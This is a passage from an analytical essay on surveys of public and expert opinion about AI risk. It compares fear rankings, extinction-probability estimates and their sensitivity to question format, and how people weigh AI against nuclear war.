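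| A terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% |

One fear about AI ranked above a loved one's serious illness by 0.1 percentage points, which is about one person in a sample this size and well within the margin of error of around 3 points. The other AI fear in the top ten, about the economy, ranked below both the serious illness and the death of a loved one. No question covered cancer or a terminal diagnosis.

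AI also ranked higher because other fears became less common. The share of people afraid of a loved one's illness dropped by 7 points in a year. Without that drop, AI would have finished well behind fear of a loved one's illness. Of the eight fears in the table with figures for both years, only world war became more common. Biological warfare and terrorist attacks entered the top ten even though fewer people were afraid of them. Tangermann quotes Ashley Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioning that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

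According to Ayhan's Turkish news report, *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, this was the first time AI had made the top ten, but also the first time Chapman had included separate questions on fears about AI. The only item that named AI on the 2025 list was about it replacing people in the workforce, which 49.2% feared. In 2026 the same fear fell outside the top ten, so it can't have been above 47.3%. The drop may be chance, but the one AI fear we can follow from year to year did not become more common.

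The list also includes nuclear weapons. In 2025, 53.7% were afraid of Russia using them, 49.8% of North Korea and 48.0% of Iran, so fear of AI taking jobs ranked between North Korea and Iran. Fear of a nuclear accident or meltdown was lower, at 43.4%. In 2026 no item that named nuclear weapons reached the top ten. Iran using them was in the top 25, just ahead of AI replacing people at work, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). World war rose from sixth place to second, and Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, thought the recent conflict with Iran was a likely reason. Many people who chose world war must have had nuclear weapons in mind, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

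The other AI fears that Marketplace mentions are about the environment and personal relationships. None of the five is about human survival, so the survey can't show how many Americans fear extinction by AI.

Chapman also found that people who use AI are less afraid of it. According to カラパイア, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid of it harming politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. The researchers could not tell whether using AI had calmed people or calmer people were more willing to use it. Seth Benzell, who studies the economics of AI at Chapman, thinks fear may fade as more people start using it.

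### Does "afraid" mean felt fear?

Chapman's question uses the language of emotion and leaves out people who are only slightly afraid, so it arguably measures real fear better than a question about concern does.

The complete list for 2025 makes this hard to believe. Of its 67 fears, corrupt government officials ranked first by a long way. More than half of Americans (53.5%) said they were afraid or very afraid of polluted oceans, rivers and lakes, while 28.6% said this of dying. The figures were 34.3% for heights, 18.6% for needles and 17.7% for flying, all of which can make people sweat and shake. Polluted water probably doesn't frighten nearly twice as many people as their own death does. More likely, many respondents use "afraid" to mean that a thing is bad and that it matters, which in the terms used here is concern.

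People also spent little time considering how they felt. Half of them finished the 2025 questionnaire, which also covered religion, politics and the news, within 12 minutes. Even if they had spent all of that time on the fears, they would have averaged less than 11 seconds on each.

The 2025 list includes several pairs of items that describe the same danger, once in general and once as something that affects the respondent personally. In one pair, 49.9% were afraid of a terrorist attack and 42.0% were afraid of being the victim of terrorism. In another, 48.8% were afraid of climate change in general and 41.5% of its impact "where I live". Clearer Thinking also found more concern about harm to society than about personal harm when it asked about AI. "AI harming the political process" describes a danger to the country, so people may well answer as citizens with an opinion about national problems.

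The fear can still be real. A person in Nebraska can be afraid of sharks and not think about them from one summer to the next. Being afraid of something, in this sense, means being ready to feel fear when it comes close, which doesn't require thinking about it the rest of the time. Most people who dread a loved one's illness don't spend their days worrying about it while everyone is well, but a phone call from a hospital can change that at once. There is no obvious event that would trigger the fear of AI harming politics in the same way. Two answers that differ by a tenth of a point on Chapman's list could therefore reflect very different feelings.

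The fear survey and Rethink Priorities' polls are compatible. About half of Americans say they are afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy, but most of them may seldom worry about it.

### Scales that measure AI anxiety

Psychologists usually measure anxiety with a set of statements instead of a single question, so that one oddly worded item affects the score less. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, two researchers in Taiwan, published a widely used scale of AI anxiety in 2022. It has 21 statements in four groups, and people rate how much they agree with each one. The first group is about learning to use AI, and the second is about AI replacing workers and making people dependent. The third is about misuse and malfunction, including the fear that AI will get out of control, and the fourth is about finding humanlike machines scary.

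A total score on this scale is hard to interpret as fear of catastrophe. Someone who dreads training on new office software and finds humanoid robots creepy can score fairly high without having thought about extinction. An earlier scale, published by Jian Li and Jin-Song Huang in 2020, is more useful here because it treats existential risk as one of eight separate kinds of AI anxiety, alongside others such as job replacement and loss of privacy.

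A person can also agree that something makes them anxious without being in an anxious state. The GAD-7, a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for anxiety disorders, measures how often in the past two weeks a person has felt nervous or been unable to stop worrying, but not why. To find out how many people are in an anxious state because of AI, a survey would need to measure both the symptoms and their cause.

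## How likely people think extinction from AI is

In a June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the median answer among all American adults would be 15% and the average 26%. The most common answer was much lower, at around 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

### Why the average misleads

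Ten people with a similar spread of opinion might answer like this, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 65, 80

Their mean answer is 26, their median is 15 (halfway between 10 and 20) and their most common answer is 1. None of them gave an answer very close to 26. The three highest answers make up 195 of the 260 points behind the mean, so the mean mostly reflects how high those three were.

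The mean also barely depends on how low the lowest answers are. If the two people who said 1% really meant one in a million, which is ten thousand times less likely, correcting their answers would only lower the mean from 26% to 25.8% and wouldn't change the median.

Comparisons with experts also depend on whether the mean or the median is used. Rethink Priorities cites a median of around 5–10% from a survey of AI researchers. The public's mean of 26% makes it look far more alarmed than the researchers, while its median of 15% looks only somewhat higher than theirs. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution instead of a single figure, and warned that people who answer with a percentage may not fully understand what it implies.

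### Longer periods, higher answers

Rethink Priorities had used words instead of numbers in its April 2023 poll, and had asked about two periods.

| Extinction caused by AI is … | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all likely | 66% | 46% |
| At least moderately likely | 9% | 22% |

The answers rose with the longer period, as they should, since anything that happens within ten years also happens within fifty. A headline writer could still report either "one in eleven" or "more than one in five" from the same poll, depending on the period.

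The April and June polls together suggest that "not at all likely" doesn't mean zero. In April, nearly half of adults chose those words for the next 50 years, but in June only 13% put the chance by 2100 at zero. The June question covered 77 years, which explains some of the difference. Many people probably also regard a 1% or even 5% chance as "not at all likely".

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a survey of 395 Americans, who estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause. The median answers were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. If the danger stayed at 1% in every half-century, the chance over *n* half-centuries would be

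1 − 0.99ⁿ

which gives 2% for 100 years and just under 10% for 500. The median answers are more than twice as high. Read literally, they imply a risk of about 4% in the second half-century and about 2% in each one after that. Somebody could believe this, perhaps because they expect the most dangerous technologies to arrive in about 50 years. But 1, 5 and 20 are also the sort of round numbers people might choose to mean "small", "a bit bigger" and "quite a lot".

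### Percentages and odds

A far larger effect appeared in a public survey that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. It also asked 912 college graduates the questions about extinction.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the survey in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The graduates first gave percentages, and their median answers fell between the superforecasters' and the specialists'. Karger at first thought the institute could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

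The institute then asked the same people again in a different way. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X".

| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Size of the fall |
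|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million therefore applies to extinction from any cause. The drop for AI was almost as steep, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance that everyone dies means 160 million deaths on average, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government using the 2% estimate would treat AI as one of the worst dangers it faced, but one using the lower estimate would hardly bother with it.

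The cause of the drop is unclear, because the institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, and people were also answering for the second time. Percentages may push answers upwards. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that most everyday percentages, such as a party's chance of winning an election, lie between about 5 and 95. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. If so, the examples may have helped them express what they had meant the first time.

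The examples may also have lowered the answers through *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. When Karger's team removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as the list let them say, which is a sensible opinion but not an estimate of its probability.

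Neither set of numbers is believable as it stands. At least half of the respondents put the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million or less, a hundred times less likely than one person's death by lightning, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence. But few of those who wrote 2% probably had a reason to choose it over 0.2%. Karger also reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested about 15% when asked on a New York Times podcast about the chance of AI causing extinction, while wanting to be optimistic and lean towards a low figure.

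This affects every lay probability, including Rethink Priorities' median of 15%, which came from a question that asked for a percentage. Denise, the dispatcher who wrote 5%, might have written "1 in a million" on a different form. She could be just as concerned, though her concern would then rest almost entirely on how bad extinction would be. A percentage from a poll is reasonable evidence that a person thinks extinction is unlikely, but it is poor evidence of how unlikely they think it is and should not be used to calculate expected deaths.

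Wording also affects specialists' answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked some AI experts for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. They asked others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both questions measure how the same probability rises over time, so the answers should have agreed, but the wording made a difference for every event in the survey.

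By September 2024, Karger's institute had not tested the odds version on specialists or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the specialists had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still divide a specialist's estimate by 600. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues accept in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events.

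Researchers can test which format gets more accurate answers by asking about small risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people favoured some formats over others.

### Likelihood and impact

A person who puts extinction at 1% may still consider it the most serious risk on a list, so some researchers ask about likelihood and severity separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered American voters and 118 AI researchers. Each person rated 18 possible harms from advanced AI, first on how likely the harm was "in the next decade or two" and then on how much impact it would have.

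Three of the harms were existential: an oppressive government run by AI, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction. Voters and researchers both rated these as much less likely but much more damaging than economic and ethical harms, such as unstable job markets or loss of privacy. Voters gave higher ratings than researchers for both likelihood and impact across the whole list, and also rated the existential harms in particular as more likely.

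Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that rating likelihood and impact separately shows what a disagreement is about. Voters and experts need to discuss what could cause the harm if they differ on likelihood, and what would follow from it if they differ on impact.

The scales were too coarse for extreme risks, though. People gave the likelihood on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%. Anyone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million had to choose 0% or overstate their estimate ten-thousand-fold by choosing 1%. The impact slider ended at "catastrophic", so respondents who had rated a terrorist attack catastrophic could not rate human extinction as worse.

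The samples were also weak. After heavy weighting, the 396 voters provided about as much information as 141 unweighted ones. The team emailed 8,000 researchers, offering $50 for ten minutes' work, and only 1.5% took part. Both groups rated existential harms low on likelihood and high on impact, and that broad pattern is probably sound. The size of the gap between voters and researchers is much less certain.

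### A lecture audience at Harvard

The audience at a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 gave much higher numbers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to the same survey before and after the event.

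About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose so much because people chose from seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to midpoints, so when the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the median rose by 20 points.

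The question also combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and respondents had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the real chance of extinction is small. The lowest range was "under 5%", so the results don't distinguish 4% from 1 in 30 million.

An audience that spends an evening on a book with that title is very different from the general public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a national poll from July 2023. Nearly half of the 89 later said they had already heard a great deal about the arguments or knew them at an expert level. The results also leave out 40 people who answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk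 annoyed them, the audience would look more persuaded than it was.

Kestin and Soares had no control group. People may revise an answer because they have had an hour to think about it, or because they sense which answer the speaker would like. Anonymous polling reduces the second effect but doesn't remove it. A better design would have asked half the audience, chosen at random, to answer after hearing a lecture on something else.

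Soares wrote the study with Kestin, and it measured his own persuasiveness as a speaker. He therefore had a stake in the results and a say in the wording and in which figures to emphasise, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their clause about unimpeded development may have raised the estimates. They took the rest of the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%.

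The changes among newcomers are more informative than the 70% figure. Of the 15 people who said they had known only a little beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny, and people rated their familiarity only after the talk. Still, the pattern fits the odds experiment, since people without a settled view change their minds most easily.

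### Can the answers at least rank people or causes?

Even if we don't take the numbers literally, they could still be useful as long as a higher answer reliably meant a greater perceived risk, much as a badly marked thermometer can show which of two rooms is warmer.

The tournament's public survey offers some support for this. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI when people gave percentages, and twice as high when they gave odds. The ratio barely changed, even though the estimates themselves were several hundred thousand times lower in the odds version. This is an easy test, because most people can see that the total risk must be at least as large as one part of it. Comparing two separate dangers in both formats would be a harder test.

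The ranking does not always hold across different surveys. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% for extinction from AI alone by 2100, while the tournament's public survey found 5% for extinction from any cause. Both asked for percentages and used the same end date, but the samples differed, and Rethink Priorities asked its question in a poll about a statement warning of extinction, days after that statement had been in the news. These differences may help explain why the figure for AI alone is higher, which cannot be true of the risks themselves because the total includes AI.

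The form used can also change which group gives the higher estimate. The public's estimate of 2% for AI was higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%, but its estimate of 1 in 30 million was more than 100,000 times lower than theirs. We can't say which group saw more risk unless both used the same form.

It is harder to tell whether people who give higher estimates see more danger in AI than others do. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, people who thought extinction by AI more likely also tended to worry more about AI, so their answers weren't random. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. A person who says 40% for AI may see a special danger in it, may think the world is fragile in general, or may tend to give high numbers whatever the question. To distinguish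 these explanations, researchers have to ask the same person about several dangers in the same format and compare the answers.

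## Whether people rate AI or nuclear war as the greater danger

More people name nuclear war than AI when pollsters ask what might end the human race, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the question is asked. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction one at a time. Sixty-six per cent were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 46% for AI, which came fifth. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked a different sample to pick the single most likely cause. Of these respondents, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the lowest share of the five named causes.

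Other formats give results in between. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a Rethink Priorities survey that gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to name the most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. YouGov from time to time asks people to choose up to three causes from a list, and its American results for August 2025 are in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

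| Question | Country and date | Nuclear war | AI | Nuclear ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned about it ending humanity | US, April 2023 | 66% | 46% | 1.4 |
| At least somewhat likely to end humanity | US, April 2023 | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | US, August 2025 | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
| Name three causes, with no list | Britain, summer 2024 | 42% | 9% | 4.7 |
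| Choose the single likeliest cause | US, April 2023 | 42% | 4% | about 10 |

Differences in country and date can't be the main reason why the ratios vary, because the smallest and the largest both come from Americans in the same month.

### Why the format matters so much

Denise, the bus dispatcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, could give answers that show all of these gaps without changing her mind. Suppose she also puts nuclear war at 8%, climate change at 6% and a pandemic at 3%. She considers all four serious, so she rates herself very concerned about each, and AI ties with nuclear war. If she can pick only one cause, she picks nuclear war. If she can pick three from a list, she picks nuclear war, climate change and AI, so AI and nuclear war tie again. If she has to type three causes herself, she types "nuclear war", "climate change" and, remembering 2020, "another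 pandemic". She would have put AI ahead of the pandemic if someone had mentioned it.

If a hundred people with Denise's views had to choose one cause, all of them would choose nuclear war. The result would look like indifference to AI, even though they all consider it nearly as dangerous, because choosing one cause doesn't show how close the other came.

Ratings have the opposite fault, because they can hide large differences in how likely people think the two dangers are. Denise might answer "very concerned" for both her 5% and her 8%, but so might someone who thought nuclear war a hundred times more likely than an AI catastrophe and dreaded both. The ratio of 1.4 therefore probably makes the two dangers look closer than people think they are.

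In 2023, 17% of Britons chose AI from YouGov's list, but a year later only 9% of Elsey and Moss's British respondents named it without one. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%. Elsey and Moss point out that nearly all their respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's chose about two on average, so one would expect most causes to score higher without a list. Elsey and Moss offer two speculative explanations for AI's lower score. People may find the idea plausible only once someone suggests it, as Denise does, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly.

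The 42% figure for nuclear weapons is almost certainly too low. It includes other weapons of mass destruction but excludes answers such as "world war", which went into a separate category. Three-quarters of respondents mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction, and many of those who wrote only "war" must have meant nuclear war. The real gap between nuclear weapons and AI was between 33 and 66 percentage points.

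### Competition from climate change

When a survey limits how many causes people can choose, whether they choose AI also depends on how they feel about the other causes. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans named AI as the most likely cause. Yet when YouGov asked about AI on its own in 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned about it ending humanity.

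Climate change probably explains part of this. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats chose it, compared with 12% of Republicans, while almost equal shares chose nuclear war (56% and 55%). A Democrat who has picked nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic has no choices left for AI. Elsey and Moss suggest a similar explanation for supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, who were unusually likely to mention AI and unlikely to mention climate change.

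This can't be the full explanation, because most people could have chosen more causes than they did. The percentages for all the causes on YouGov's list add up to 208, so the average respondent chose about two. Many people who left AI out could have added it without dropping another cause. The party gap on AI was also small enough to be due to chance in a sample of that size, though its appearance in two surveys makes that less likely.

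### Has AI caught up?

YouGov's British results go back furthest. *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most …* gives the 2016 figure for nuclear war, and *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial …* (2023) gives the figures for AI. For January 2025, Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, written for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reports that two-thirds of Britons chose nuclear war.

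| Britain, up to three causes | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 5% |
| January 2022 | 43% | – |
| Early 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | 61% | 7% |
| 2023 | 55% | 17% |
| January 2025 | about 67% | – |

AI's share more than tripled between 2016 and 2023, but nuclear war's share rose by 17 percentage points, so its lead over AI grew from 33 points to 38.

American figures from late 2025 look much the same. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) repeated the August survey's question in September and found 51% for nuclear war and 12% for AI. Both had dropped by 4 points, so the gap stayed at 39 points. The drop for AI is about as large as chance alone could produce. Respondents had just answered ten questions about religion and the end of the world, which may have turned their thoughts elsewhere.

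The best evidence that more people now see AI as a serious danger comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 people in each survey, the last increase is larger than chance would normally produce between two random samples, but these respondents came from an opt-in panel. The Observatory calls its method rough because some participants clearly don't take the questions seriously.

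These results also cover only AI's share, so AI may have pushed asteroids or pandemics off people's lists while nuclear war stayed where it was. One commenter on the Observatory's post objected that someone can know all about AI risk and still think three other causes more likely. That's a good objection to the Observatory's use of the figure as a measure of awareness. It matters less here, because the question is whether AI has moved up people's lists, and in these surveys it has.

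AI has overtaken nuclear weapons in some rankings of risks that aren't about extinction. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of about 11,000 people in eleven countries, who rated 32 risks to their own country. In the combined ranking for the G7 countries, "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 29th in 2021 to 17th in 2025, while the use of nuclear weapons by an aggressor was 23rd in both years. AI also ranked above nuclear weapons in the combined ranking for Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

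The way the index is calculated raises AI's ranking. People score each risk from 0 to 10 on how great it is overall and answer questions on how bad the damage would be, how soon it might come, whether it is growing and how well prepared their country is. The conference converts every answer to a ten-point scale on which higher means worse, adds the five scores and doubles the total. Someone might give nuclear weapons 10 for damage, 3 for how soon and 5 for everything else, for a total of 28 and an index of 56. If the same person gives AI 6 for damage, 8 for how soon, 7 for growth and 6 for the rest, the total is 33 and the index is 66. AI then ranks higher even though this person thinks a nuclear attack would do far more damage. The AI item can also include lost jobs and faulty software, which are already happening.

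No survey published in 2026 seems to have asked people to compare AI and nuclear war as causes of extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% for AI in September 2026 is higher than YouGov's 66% for nuclear weapons in 2023, but Quinnipiac's wording was much milder, so the figures don't show that people now rate AI as the greater danger. The latest direct comparison is still the one from September 2025, a year before the public warnings from inside the AI companies.

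### Ukraine, Iran and the end of New START

A war can change these answers quickly. In January 2022, 43% of Britons thought nuclear war was one of the most likely causes of human extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov found that the share had risen to 61%, while the shares for all other causes stayed about the same. Three years later, the share naming nuclear war was still well above its level before the war.

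The 2026 war with Iran might have had a similar effect on Americans, but Chapman University's fear survey, the only one that allows a comparison, shows little sign of it. In 2025, 48.0% were afraid of Iran using nuclear weapons. In April 2026, when the conflict was recent, that fear was still outside the top ten, and the tenth-ranked fear was at 47.3%, so it can't have risen. If Chapman asked about Russia again in 2026, fear of a Russian nuclear attack fell by more than 6 points.

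Fear of another world war rose, but the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Perhaps people thought a country under attack and without a working nuclear bomb was less likely to use one, while the fighting made a wider war easier to imagine.

Polls taken before and after the war used different questions, so their results can't be compared directly. In November 2025, a YouGov poll found that 46% of Americans thought it likely that the United States would be in a nuclear war within ten years, as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025). In July 2026, YouGov (2026) found 82% of Americans concerned about Iran possessing nuclear weapons and 85% concerned about North Korea, but people can be concerned about a country having nuclear weapons without expecting a nuclear war.

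New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. No survey seems to have measured how its expiry affected public fears, and that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the war because the two came so close together.

### Agreeing that AI belongs "alongside" nuclear war

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Another 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

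In April, only 4% of Americans had called AI the most likely cause of extinction. If both polls describe the same public, at least 55% of adults agreed with the statement without ranking AI first. These views are consistent, because several dangers can be serious enough to belong "alongside" one another, however people rank them.

People may want the government to prepare for a danger even if they don't think it is one of the most likely causes of extinction. In early 2022, YouGov asked people in Britain which dangers the government should make contingency plans for and which were the most likely causes of extinction. Seventy-two per cent wanted plans for the bees dying out, but only 16% thought it one of the most likely causes. For nuclear war, the figures were 79% and 43%. People seem to approve of precautions against almost anything that sounds serious, which is a reason to be cautious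 about the 59% who agreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities itself warned that people who agree with it might not support policies that gave AI as much priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

Agreement varies widely between groups. It was 70% among voters in July 2023, about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in April 2024, and 93% among people who came to hear Nate Soares at Harvard in 2026. The undergraduate figure comes from *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which was sent to every undergraduate and kept 273 responses after a reading check. Students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree, and computer science students were overrepresented, so the figure for all undergraduates may have been lower.

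The students' age may be part of the reason. In Rethink Priorities' poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement. That is odd, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as the oldest Americans to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Some young people may have disagreed because the statement's list of global priorities leaves out climate change, which 49% of under-30s chose as a likely cause of extinction in August 2025.

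The Harvard survey also asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words. Hirabayashi and colleagues sorted the answers into 134 entries, of which 44 were about job losses and nine about extinction. Extinction was therefore low on the list even among concerns about AI, although two in five of the students thought preventing it should be a global priority.

The abstract of the Harvard study describes these students as believing that extinction risk from AI should be treated "with the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement they agreed to was weaker, although it is natural to read it that way, and some of the students may have done so. Nobody asked them how they read it, but a pollster could find out by following the statement with a question about which of the three dangers should get the most money.

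### Forecasters: extinction or mass death?

People who estimate risks, whether professionally or as a serious hobby, don't all rate nuclear war as the greater danger. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. It defined *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

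| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The order flips because of what they expected to happen after a catastrophe began. Extinction is the extreme case of catastrophe, so dividing one forecast by the other gives a rough idea of how often a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone:

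P(extinction | catastrophe) ≈ P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

The estimated chance of extinction divided by the estimated chance of catastrophe is 0.074 / 4, or about 1 in 54, for nuclear weapons and 0.38 / 2.13, or about 1 in 6, for AI. A nuclear war would end with survivors in remote places, but a hostile AI might keep looking for them.

Even when asked about "extinction", lay people rank AI and nuclear war in the same order as superforecasters do for catastrophe. Many may be picturing ruined cities and billions of deaths rather than the death of everyone. The surveys in this section can't confirm that, because none asked the same people to compare the two dangers for both catastrophe and extinction.

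The specialists' forecasts were higher for AI than for nuclear war on both outcomes. But AI specialists made the AI forecasts and nuclear specialists made the nuclear ones, so the 12% and the 8% in their column don't show how any one group ranked the two dangers. Each group may overrate the danger it studies. Recruitment may also have affected the results, since about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to AI risk.

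These forecasts are also old. The participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison since. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, but GPT-4 alone seems to have cost about $60 million. They also said they would more than quadruple their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction if AI matched human abilities across the board by 2070. That looks much more likely now than it did in 2022, so they would probably give a higher estimate today.

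The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would spend money on reducing these risks. Given an extra $10,000, both groups put the largest share into AI. The organisers then asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. In the survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the most and AI the second most. They may have thought nuclear war deserved more money in total but AI was getting too little of what the world already spends.

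## Why people judge the two dangers differently

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults, recruited on Prolific, whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and had them briefly explain their answers. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Lance Bush sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and David Moss reviewed the coding. A comment could count towards more than one theme.

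| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Many of the people who put other priorities first compared AI with nuclear war, which the statement mentions. One wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", which seems to refer to the scale of the damage. Another considered nuclear wars "much more severe at this moment", which is partly about timing.

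Many people did not make AI a priority because it couldn't kill everyone in 2023, but they didn't explain why preparations could wait. "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages," one complained. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this reason may be less common now. But people also put present problems first in three later experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, participants were more concerned about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and dramatic warnings did not displace their concern about immediate harms.

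Climate change was a common competing concern, especially among the young. Of the people under the median age of 30 who disagreed with the statement, 43.3% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older people who disagreed. This gives some support to the idea that young adults disagreed partly because of climate change.

The 36% is a share of the dissenters, or only about 11% of everyone surveyed. Most Americans who rank nuclear war above AI probably agree with the statement, and Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed. Moss also warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may come up with a plausible reason when asked.

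### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists can study risk perception without relying on people to know their own reasons. In the *psychometric approach*, people rate many hazards for riskiness and for other qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary. Researchers then check which qualities go with high risk ratings. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked students, members of two civic organisations and a group of experts about 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

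Each person rated the hazards on nine such qualities, and many of the ratings rose and fell together. For example, risks that people took voluntarily usually also seemed well known and controllable. Slovic's team used *factor analysis*, a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying ones, and found that two were enough. Psychologists usually call them *dread* and *unknown*. Hazards high on dread seem deadly, catastrophic and beyond control, while those high on the unknown scale, or unfamiliarity, seem new and poorly understood.

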